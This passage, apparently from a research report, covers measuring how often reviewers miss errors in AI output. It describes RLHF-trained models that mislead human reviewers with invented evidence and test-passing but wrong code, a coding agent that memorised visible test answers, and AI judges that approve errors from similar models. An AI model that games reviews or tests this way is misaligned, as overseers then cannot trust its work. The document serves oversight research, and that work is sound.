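Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, and that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones such as full debates. Both models date from 2023. The second experiment still gives the hospital a reason to have a pharmacist recheck its dose conversions instead of giving its ordinary reviewers another 20 minutes, because the extra time might only make them more confident in the planner's mistakes.

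### Expert verdicts on AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used experts who had already spent months on the same question. The researchers took one question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and criticised poorly justified data and conclusions that went far beyond the experiments. When the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found many of the same weaknesses.

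Earlier reviews had mostly caught these flaws. When the agents reviewed their own work, they raised many of the same points, but they listed the serious problems among many minor ones and usually returned a "weak reject" where the experts rejected more firmly. One external AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. But the experts graded the final versions, so its approvals can't be scored directly against their verdicts.

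No human reviewers had approved the papers, so the experiment measures the quality of the agents' research rather than the reviewers' miss rate. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a check of eleven AI-generated preprints released by OpenAI, each claiming progress on a central problem. An AI tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had overlooked, but the main conclusions held after revision. Liu works with the tool's developers, and the eleven preprints were not a random sample of AI proofs.

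The internal review missed eleven errors or none, depending on what counts as an error. A referee might want every faulty step corrected, while someone who needs only the final theorem might not care. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) used the looser standard in another audit, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, for which they read 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any of the principal results, although one specialist wanted major revisions to a chapter. Neither audit gives a miss rate, because nobody reports how many faulty proofs OpenAI's own checks had stopped.

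*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes a design closer to the hospital's. An AI judge sorted proofs that Claude Opus had written for propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. Two of the paper's authors, both trained in mathematics, then rechecked all 29 proofs that the AI checks had flagged as wrong, and confirmed 26. They also rechecked a random 18 of the 371 proofs in one of the categories for correct work. That sample is too small to estimate a miss rate. Even if all 18 were sound, up to about 15% of the 371 could be wrong, which would mean more than 50 missed errors, compared with 26 caught.

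### Errors that experts miss

Experts have blind spots too. In *FindTheFlaws*, a single clinician recognised fewer than half of the flawed medical answers. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into a formal language that a computer can check, and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For 7 other theorems, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

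If experts raise no false alarms, their estimate of the number of missed errors is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. In the sampling example, experts found 8 errors in 88 approved plans. If they noticed only half of the errors in those plans, reviewers would have missed about 160 errors in total instead of 80. If experts also noticed every error in the rejected plans, the true miss rate would be 62% instead of 44%. The estimated miss rate is a lower bound too if experts are at least as good at finding the errors that reviewers caught as the ones that reviewers missed. This is likely, since an error that is obvious to reviewers is usually obvious to experts.

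False alarms push the estimate up, and they matter most when errors are rare. If 1% of approved plans are wrong and experts mistakenly flag 2% of the sound ones, about two-thirds of the errors they report will be false alarms. The hospital should confirm each reported error, for example by running the plan on copies of the records.

The excess miss rate could be too low or too high. Experts who know the engineers' usual mistakes but not the planner's stranger ones will overlook more of the planner errors that reviewers missed, so the hospital will underestimate clustering. If the experts recognise AI-written plans and read them more suspiciously, the hospital may overestimate it.

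One way to look for errors that experts miss is to repeat the recheck with stronger and stronger reviewers. Suppose a pharmacist finds 3 errors in the 88 approved plans after spending an hour on each and 8 after spending a day on each, and a team finds 15 after spending a week on each. The count is still rising, so there are probably more to find. If the team found only 9, the hospital could be more confident that few errors of the kind these people can recognise remained. But the count would also level off if all the reviewers shared a blind spot.

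The hospital can also test the experts on completed migrations whose results it already knows. If they find 40 of 50 known errors that ordinary reviewers missed, they probably overlook about a fifth of such errors, and the estimate of 80 missed errors should rise to 100. The reliability of this correction depends on how closely the new errors resemble the old ones. Researchers can run a similar test with questions they have answered but not published, so that the planner can't look up the answers, but this covers only questions that people have managed to answer.

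Better tools can leave experts with less to check. Once a mathematician has written a theorem and its proof in a formal language, a computer can verify every step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. That check isn't trivial. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* notes that one public collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections for mistranslation by October 2026. The hospital's equivalent is a program that compares the records before and after a migration, which can catch errors in the allergy lists only if somebody told it to compare them.

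None of these remedies fully solves the problem when the planner knows more than any available expert. In that case, a low estimated miss rate could mean that few errors got past the reviewers, or that the experts couldn't recognise the ones that did. Errors discovered after approval may eventually show which is true, but by then the hospital will have carried out the plans.

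## Comparing error rates where reviewers can and cannot see

Expert rechecks are expensive, and experts miss errors too. The hospital can avoid much of the expense by giving the planner tasks to which the hospital already knows the right answers. It can then sort the planner's errors into those that the reviewers' checks can reveal and those that they can't.

Suppose reviewers check each plan by running it on copies of the records and counting the records before and after. For 100 old migrations, the hospital also has the finished records, so it can compare every field. A plan that loses 50 records fails both checks, so its error counts as detectable. A plan that gives one patient's allergies to another passes the reviewers' check but fails the full comparison, so its error counts as undetectable.

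The method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks whose right answers the experimenter knows and the planner has never seen.
2. Have the planner do each task, then apply both the reviewers' check and the full check.
3. Count the detectable errors and the undetectable ones separately.
4. Do the same for a reference planner, or for the same planner before training, and compare the counts.

If reviewers apply their check perfectly and approve everything that passes, their miss rate equals the share of all errors that the check cannot detect. Tired or hurried reviewers will also miss some detectable errors.

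The comparison is simplest in programming, where a developer gives an AI model a set of visible tests, approves any program that passes them, and keeps a larger set hidden. The visible tests serve as the review, and the blind spot is whatever they don't cover. An experimenter can't list in advance what human reviewers will overlook, so has to record their verdicts instead.

### Human reviewers before and after approval training

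Wen and colleagues took this approach in the experiment on approval training mentioned earlier. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers hired online could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The researchers had already dismissed some recruits for carelessness or for agreeing blindly with the model, so the rest were probably more careful than average.

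The training used three rewards. For one version of the reading model, the reward came from a second model that imitated people's judgements of whether an argued answer was correct. For another, it came from a model of general preferences, based on a public website where people compare chatbots' replies. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembled the simple tests that reviewers had written in the pilot. This last reward correlated with the reviewers' later verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

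| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged correctness | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, although reviewers approved more of their work. In the first reading set-up, reviewers judging the trained model were less accurate than random guessing.

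The miss rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. Each reading question had two possible answers, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong one, and the rise in the miss rate on this task comes entirely from the arguments. The programs could be wrong in different ways, so the comparison on the programming task is less exact.

Each miss rate is based on roughly 100 questions. If reviewers gave one independent verdict on each answer, the 95% confidence interval for the 18.3-point rise in programming would be about 5 to 32 points. The rises of about 24 points in reading are less likely to be due to chance.

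Nobody told the models to mislead or trained them on examples of deception. The reviewers and questions were comparable before and after training, and reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). The rise in the miss rate therefore measures how training changed the way the errors looked.

On programming tasks, the earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the reviewer wrote. For one problem, the earlier model's program passed 58% of the full tests and the trained model's passed 27%, but the trained model's program fooled its reviewer. It was also harder to read, with nested loops and no separate functions, so the reviewer had to rely on tests. On reading tasks, the earlier model sometimes argued for one answer and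 then switched to the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a certain cue. On the programming model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. This could mean that the model had no internal record of doing anything wrong, or that the detector was measuring the wrong signal. Either way, the hospital couldn't rely on a detector built to catch deliberate sabotage to find errors of this kind.

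### How far the result extends

The main criticism of the experiment is that the reading model usually couldn't see enough of the story to answer and the reward model couldn't see it at all. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* adds that the reading model chose answer B 88.5% of the time before the reward training began. When the critics repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time. Its errors were mostly wrong guesses that it then argued for, and they may have little in common with the errors of a model that has read the story.

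The programming task had milder faults. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (word fragments). The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read.

The original researchers replied that they had meant the reward to be flawed, because people with little time can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable defence of using an imperfect reward, but most developers would at least let the model read the question. The critics also restored the shortened stories while keeping a newer model and their revised prompts. Accuracy then no longer fell as training raised the reward, so part of the original result seems to depend on details of the set-up. But without new human reviews, the critics can't tell whether the miss rate would still rise.

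Even without these faults, the experiment would be only a rough guide to current planners. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and their reading accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be subtler.

Longer reviews would probably lower the miss rate before and after training, but the gap between those two rates could grow or shrink. The programming reward was also unusually weak. A model that has to pass 30 varied tests has much less room for hidden errors than one that has to pass only the two easiest. The experiment is most relevant to training in which the reward checks little more than a hurried reviewer would.

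### Shares, differences and counts

A rising miss rate is easy to misread. Suppose training changes the hospital's planner as follows, and reviewers catch every detectable error:

| Errors per 100 plans | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | 20 | 5 |
| Undetectable | 10 | 9 |
| All errors | 30 | 14 |
| Undetectable share | 33% | 64% |

Although the undetectable share of errors almost doubles, the number of undetected errors falls from 10 to 9, so the hospital is slightly better off if the errors are equally serious. If reviewers approve every sound plan, the chance that an approved plan is wrong also falls, from 10 in 80 (12.5%) to 9 in 95 (9.5%).

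The count of undetected errors is the right figure for choosing between the two versions because it measures the expected harm from a given number of plans. The hospital still needs to watch the total if it changes how many plans it commissions. It might commission twice as many after seeing rejections fall from 20 to 5 per 100, and it would then have 18 undetected errors instead of the original 10.

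The share helps estimate how many errors reviewers miss from the number they catch. Before training, one error got through for every two that reviewers caught, but after training, nine got through for every five caught. If the hospital kept using the old ratio, it would see 5 rejections and expect 2.5 missed errors, when the true number is 9.

The difference between the shares, 31 percentage points, is the excess miss rate with the earlier version as the reference. It measures how far training shifted the mix of errors towards the blind spot, but we can't tell from it whether detectable errors fell or undetectable ones rose. If detectable errors had stayed at 20 and undetectable ones had risen from 10 to 36, the share would also have risen from 33% to 64%. The excess miss rate would be the same, but the hospital would have more than three times as many undetected errors as before.

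In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the share of errors that reviewers missed and the number they missed probably both rose. Reading accuracy under the general-preference reward fell from about 52% to 50%. If the published miss rates held for all wrong answers, undetected errors would have risen from about 22 to 35 per 100 answers. This is worse than the hospital example, where training removed many of the errors that reviewers could see.

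### Why the comparison needs a control

A comparison of the planner before and after training can't show that reviewer approval caused the change. Almost any training might remove easy errors first, and easy errors are often the ones reviewers notice. The hospital's developer would need to train a control model from the same starting point, on the same tasks and for the same time, but reward it for correct answers instead of approved ones. Here are two possible results:

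| | Detectable errors | Undetectable errors | Undetectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Trained on approval | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| Control, if approval is to blame | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| Control, if approval makes no difference | 5 | 9 | 64% |

If the control makes 8 detectable and 4 undetectable errors, training on approval has left 5 undetectable errors that training on correctness would have removed. The earlier before-and-after figures don't show this difference, since undetectable errors fell in them. If the control ends up with 5 detectable and 9 undetectable errors, training on approval didn't cause the higher share of undetectable errors, and the remaining errors are harder both to remove and to see.

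Wen and colleagues trained such a control, rewarding the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Human reviewers judged the control's answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the miss rate increased much less than under the original rewards. This supports the idea that the flawed reward, rather than reward training in general, made the errors more convincing.

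In the reading task, however, only the control's choice of answer counted, not how well it argued. Reviewers found its explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure, which the researchers recorded as not approving. Some of the control's advantage may therefore come from poor explanations, which also make right answers harder to approve. The programming control doesn't have this problem, and reviewers' confidence in its programs better matched whether the programs were correct.

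The hospital can run this kind of control only on tasks with known answers. On other tasks, it can't tell which plans are correct, so it can reward the planner only for getting the reviewers' approval.

### Visible and hidden tests for coding agents

Newer experiments replace the human reviewer with a set of tests, which makes it possible to study much larger programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system. Reference solutions ran from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, 59 on average, that checked one feature at a time. A further 93 or so hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification said they should. Across about 2,000 runs, the researchers measured:

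> gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most set-ups. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps between the two scores. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the gap exceeded by only one run in ten grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

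Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. The undetectable share would be nearly useless here. If every program passes the visible tests, all the remaining errors are undetectable, so the share is 100% for every model and only the number of hidden failures distinguishes the best from the worst.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap" and argue that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. That is true of a perfect program, but an imperfect one can have a gap even if it wasn't adapted to the visible tests. Suppose each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others, and each visible test uses one feature while each hidden test uses three. The program would pass 90% of the visible tests and 0.9³, or 73%, of the hidden ones. The gap is 17 points because each hidden test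 gives the program more chances to fail.

The researchers' inspection of the programs suggests that much of the gap came from ordinary mistakes. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built parts that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share the information they needed. To measure clustering, the researchers would need a reference gap, for example from programs written by engineers or agents who had the specification but not the visible tests.

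The clearest evidence of adaptation comes from how the agents chose between drafts. In one run, an agent wrote an honest program that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that had memorised the expected answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the memorised version because its visible score was higher. The hospital could make the same mistake without training its planner if it asked for ten drafts of each plan and kept the one that did best on the reviewers' check.

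Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On a task to build a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. More visible tests seem to help when an agent could have avoided an error but had no reason to, and much less when the task is too hard. The gap can also shrink because the agent starts to fail more visible tests, which is not an improvement, so the hospital should report both scores as well as the gap.

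Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, because no finite set of tests, including hidden ones, covers every way people might use it.

### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

Another way to look for errors that tests miss is to ask the software's maintainers. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often worked as intended, but maintainers couldn't have used it without more work. METR checked one attempt per task for missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting faults and other quality problems.

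A larger study, METR (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark scores an AI model's patch, or proposed change to the code, with tests based on the original human solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems, along with 47 of the original human patches. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had originally accepted.

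METR used this 68% as a baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 points lower than their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Even if the hospital approved patches on the tests alone, these figures would not be its undetected error rate. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they were untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. The hospital would want to count the two kinds of rejection separately, because untidy code makes later work harder but isn't an error like a wrong drug dose.

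The human patches are also a poor source of reference errors because the people who wrote them could usually revise them after feedback, while the AI models had one attempt. METR therefore warns against treating the study as a fair contest between people and AI. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty in the baseline.

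METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their adjusted scores from maintainers. If this difference is real, it would suggest that developers were making faster progress on what tests can detect than on everything else. But the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, and was no longer statistically significant, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results may not apply to later models.

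### When the answer key is wrong

Every comparison in this section depends on knowing which outputs are wrong. If an answer key marks a right answer as wrong, reviewers who correctly approve it appear to have missed an error, so the key's mistake looks like a blind spot in the reviewers.

Mistakes in the answer key can make errors appear to cluster in reviewers' blind spots. Suppose the key wrongly marks 5% of right answers as errors, while reviewers approve every right answer and miss 30% of real errors, whichever planner made them.

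| Per 1,000 answers | Earlier planner | Later planner |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 400 | 100 |
| Real errors that reviewers miss | 120 | 30 |
| Right answers that the key marks wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Recorded errors | 430 | 145 |
| Recorded misses | 150 | 75 |
| Recorded miss rate | 35% | 52% |

The later planner's true excess miss rate is zero, although it appears to be 17 points. The planner gives more right answers, so the faulty key marks more of them wrong, while real errors become rarer. If a planner made no errors, every recorded error would be false and the recorded miss rate would be 100%.

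Answer keys this bad are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems and 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The rest of the benchmark probably has fewer faulty tests, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed. But a strong model's recorded errors come largely from these problems, so many of the solutions marked wrong may be correct.

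METR's check on the same benchmark is more reassuring. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small, so the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%. The two results can also both be true, because a test may be able to reject correct solutions even if the patches it has rejected so far were bad, and METR's maintainers could turn down a working patch because of its style.

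OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but a later audit found flaws in it too. OpenAI attributes some of these flaws to the tests, which programmers wrote to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. A hospital that compared each new plan with the one its engineers had used would similarly reject sound plans that used a different approach.

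Mathematics benchmarks can have the same trouble, even though their answers look more clear-cut. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI has found errors in FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard problems.

An answer key can also be too lenient. In METR's study, maintainers found that some patches didn't fix the problem even though they passed all the benchmark's tests. An experimenter who used those tests as ground truth would have recorded these patches as correct and left their errors out of both the detectable and undetectable counts.

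A planner that has seen a benchmark's answers will make few errors of any kind on it, and its score will be weak evidence of how it performs on new work. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce original human solutions from SWE-bench Verified, presumably because their training data included them.

Comparing two planners on the same questions partly protects against a faulty answer key. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, both versions of the model had chosen the same answer, so a mistake in the key couldn't add false errors to only one version, though it could still distort the size of the rise. The programming comparison is less protected, because a test that wrongly rejects one program may correctly reject another.

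The hospital can also have someone confirm each recorded miss before counting it. In the example with 1,000 answers, this means rechecking 75 of the later planner's answers, 45 of which would turn out to be right. The hospital should also recheck a random sample of the plans that passed every check, since an error that gets past both the reviewers and the answer key won't be recorded as a miss.

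## What overlapping mistakes among reviewers reveal

Comparing visible and hidden checks works only on tasks with known answers. For new plans, the hospital can have two reviewers check each plan separately and then compare their lists of errors. If the lists have little in common, the plans probably contain many errors that neither reviewer found. If the lists are nearly identical, the reviewers may have found almost everything, or they may share a blind spot.

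Overlap also matters when the reviewer is an AI model, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the planner may approve plans that contain them. Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, which is easier than measuring what they overlook as reviewers.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Biologists estimate animal populations by a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. The same reasoning applies to two reviewers who find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common:

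> estimated total errors = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so those 30 are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about 60. Together the reviewers found 50, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

Mills's formula is the same calculation, with seeded errors as the marked animals. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Basin proposed in 1973 to replace the seeded errors with those found by a first tester. The hospital then doesn't need to invent any errors, but it still has to assume that the two reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find.

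Blind spots violate the second assumption. Suppose the planner makes 100 errors, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding an easy error and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average:

| | Errors | Each reviewer finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 54 | 48.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 32.4 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 49 | 33 |

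The estimated total is 58 × 58 ÷ 49, or about 69. The reviewers found 67 errors between them, so the hospital would conclude that 2 remain when the true number is 33. The lists overlap heavily because both reviewers found most of the easy errors, and this overlap provides almost no information about the hard ones.

The size of the mistake depends on the covariance between the two reviewers' chances of finding each error:

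> estimate ≈ true total × (product of mean detection rates) ÷ (product of mean detection rates + covariance)

In the example, the product is 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.336 and the covariance is 0.154, which gives 69 again. If the covariance is negative, the estimate is too high. Program 2 in the railway experiment had eight faults. Its average results imply an estimate of 6.7 from two code checkers but 9.2 from a code checker and a tester. The code checker and the tester tended to find different faults, so their overlap was small and the estimate was too high.

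If the hospital could sort the errors into easy and hard, it could apply the formula to each group and get the right answers, 60 and 40. But the two reviewers have only a one-in-three chance of finding even one hard error in common, and if they have none in common, the formula divides by zero.

### Results from software inspections

Briand and colleagues report that Eick and colleagues were the first to apply the method to software inspections. Eick's team didn't know how many defects their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is weak evidence, because inspectors with a shared blind spot would also find a low estimate plausible.

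Briand and colleagues tested the method on documents that described what various programs should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, which people had made while writing it or developers had noticed later. Six to eight software professionals at a NASA centre had separately read each document. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six of these readers and compared each team's estimate of the number of defects with the true number.

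The estimates were usually too low. With two inspectors, the version closest to the simple formula had a median error of −45%, so a typical estimate for a document with 20 defects would be 11. Two other versions had median errors of −36% and −52%. With three inspectors, the median errors of all three versions were still between −28% and −34%. Briand and colleagues concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The true bias may be worse, since the known total left out defects that nobody noticed.

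They also tried to correct the estimates by multiplying them by a factor calculated from other documents. This removed most of the bias on average, but with two inspectors it made the estimates two to four times as variable. The corrected estimates were still far too low for some documents and were now too high for others.

Other experiments mostly found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute it to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. They had people look for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text, and the basic method underestimated the total. Putting mistakes that only one person had found into a separate group made the estimate too high. In a later experiment on program code, the basic method overestimated the number of defects, apparently because the inspectors had already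 found nearly all of them.

Simply asking inspectors what share of the defects they found might do as well. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of such guesses was zero. This means the guesses were too high about as often as they were too low, but individual guesses could still be far off.

### Allowing for errors that are harder to find

Some estimators don't assume that all errors are equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues recommend one of these, the jackknife, for teams of at least four experienced inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), a paper on software tests by large groups of people, cites a systematic review that named the three most effective estimators in software engineering. Two of the three, including the jackknife, allow for unequal difficulty.

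The other comes from the statistician Anne Chao, and ecologists often use it to estimate how many species a survey missed. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, explain how it works. With T reviewers, let Q₁ be the number of errors that exactly one reviewer found and Q₂ the number that exactly two found. Then:

> lower bound on total errors = errors found + [(T − 1) ÷ T] × Q₁² ÷ (2 × Q₂)

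The formula ignores errors that most reviewers found, since these reveal little about the ones that everyone missed. It gives a lower bound because the missed errors are, on average, at least as hard to find as the ones on only one or two lists. With two reviewers who find equal numbers of errors, it gives the same answer as the simple formula, so it offers no protection in the earlier example. More reviewers help a great deal:

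| Reviewers | Errors found by at least one | Chao's estimate of errors still missing | Errors actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 2 | 33 |
| 4 | 74 | 11 | 26 |
| 6 | 79 | 21 | 21 |

With six reviewers, nearly all the easy errors are on at least three lists. The errors on only one or two lists are therefore almost all hard ones, like the errors every reviewer missed, so the estimate is about right.

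This success depends on the reviewers having some chance of finding each hard error. Suppose 20 of the 40 hard errors are invisible to all six reviewers, perhaps because none of them knows how the old system stored drug doses. The reviewers would then find 69 errors and estimate that 10 remain, when 31 do. The estimate is still a valid lower bound, but the hospital would be wrong to treat it as the number of errors left.

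More data wouldn't solve this. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found that reasonable models of how detectability varies can predict almost identical overlaps for populations of very different sizes. The problem is most obvious when some members of the population can't be detected at all, but Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models*, found that it persists even when every member has some minimum chance of detection. The estimate depends on which model the analyst assumes, and the overlap data can't be used to tell which model is right.

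False alarms cause the opposite problem. If each of the six reviewers also reports three sound steps as errors, and no two flag the same step, Q₁ rises from about 14 to 32 and Chao's estimate of the missing errors rises from 21 to 108. The hospital needs to confirm each reported error before counting it. It also needs to recognise when two reviewers have described the same error differently, which is why two people merged the inspectors' lists for the NASA data.

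It is easy to collect six lists from AI reviewers, but six runs of the same model are not independent. If each run finds the same 58 of the 100 errors, the lists overlap completely and the estimated total is 58. The hospital would think it had found every error when 42 were still in the plans. It therefore has to know how alike the AI reviewers are before it can interpret their agreement.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

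One common measure is error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image-recognition systems with people. It starts from the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate models will often both be right by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies would have:

> error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

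Suppose a planner and an AI reviewer each answer 100 questions about record migration. The planner gets 90 right and the reviewer 80. They are both right on 78 questions and both wrong on 8, so the observed agreement is 86%. Chance agreement is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 74%. Error consistency is (0.86 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. A score of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean they were right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

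This measure treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called CAPA, which counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. If each question has four options, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same wrong option a third of the time, and CAPA accounts for this when it calculates chance agreement.

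In the example, error consistency is 0.46 regardless of which wrong answers the planner and the reviewer gave to the 8 questions they both missed. CAPA is 0.49 if their wrong answers all matched, but only 0.20 if none did. The difference matters for review because a reviewer who believes the planner's wrong answer will probably approve it, while one who believes a different wrong answer will probably reject the plan, though for a bad reason.

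CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top choices differ, but both models are almost evenly split. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its probabilities.

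Neither measure can replace a miss rate, for the same reason that a correlation coefficient can't. In the earlier example of the careful and careless planners, suppose the reviewers would themselves fail the 40 tasks in their blind spot. Error consistency is then 0.06 for the careful planner and 0.33 for the careless one, even though the reviewers miss every error the careful planner makes.

### How similar AI models' mistakes are

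*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On another, answered by 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

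After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed 2 percentage points more often on the first set and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. The hospital therefore can't assume that models with different brand names will make different mistakes.

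The researchers then simulated an AI judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In this simulation:

> judge's miss rate = share of the planner's errors on which the judge is also wrong × share of those with the same wrong answer

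If the judge would also get 70% of the planner's missed questions wrong, and would give the same wrong answer as the planner on 60% of those, it would approve 42% of the planner's errors. The 60% figure alone is not enough to calculate this.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. Similar models also tend to be more accurate, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

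In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. This ranking was wrong, because the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, 51% to 41%.

These scores are the share of all answers that a judge approved, not the share of wrong answers it approved. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and a judge approves 60% of one model's answers and 50% of the other's. The extra approvals could be wrong answers that the judge failed to catch, or right answers that it accepted more readily because it can answer the same questions correctly. Telling these apart requires separate approval rates for right and wrong answers.

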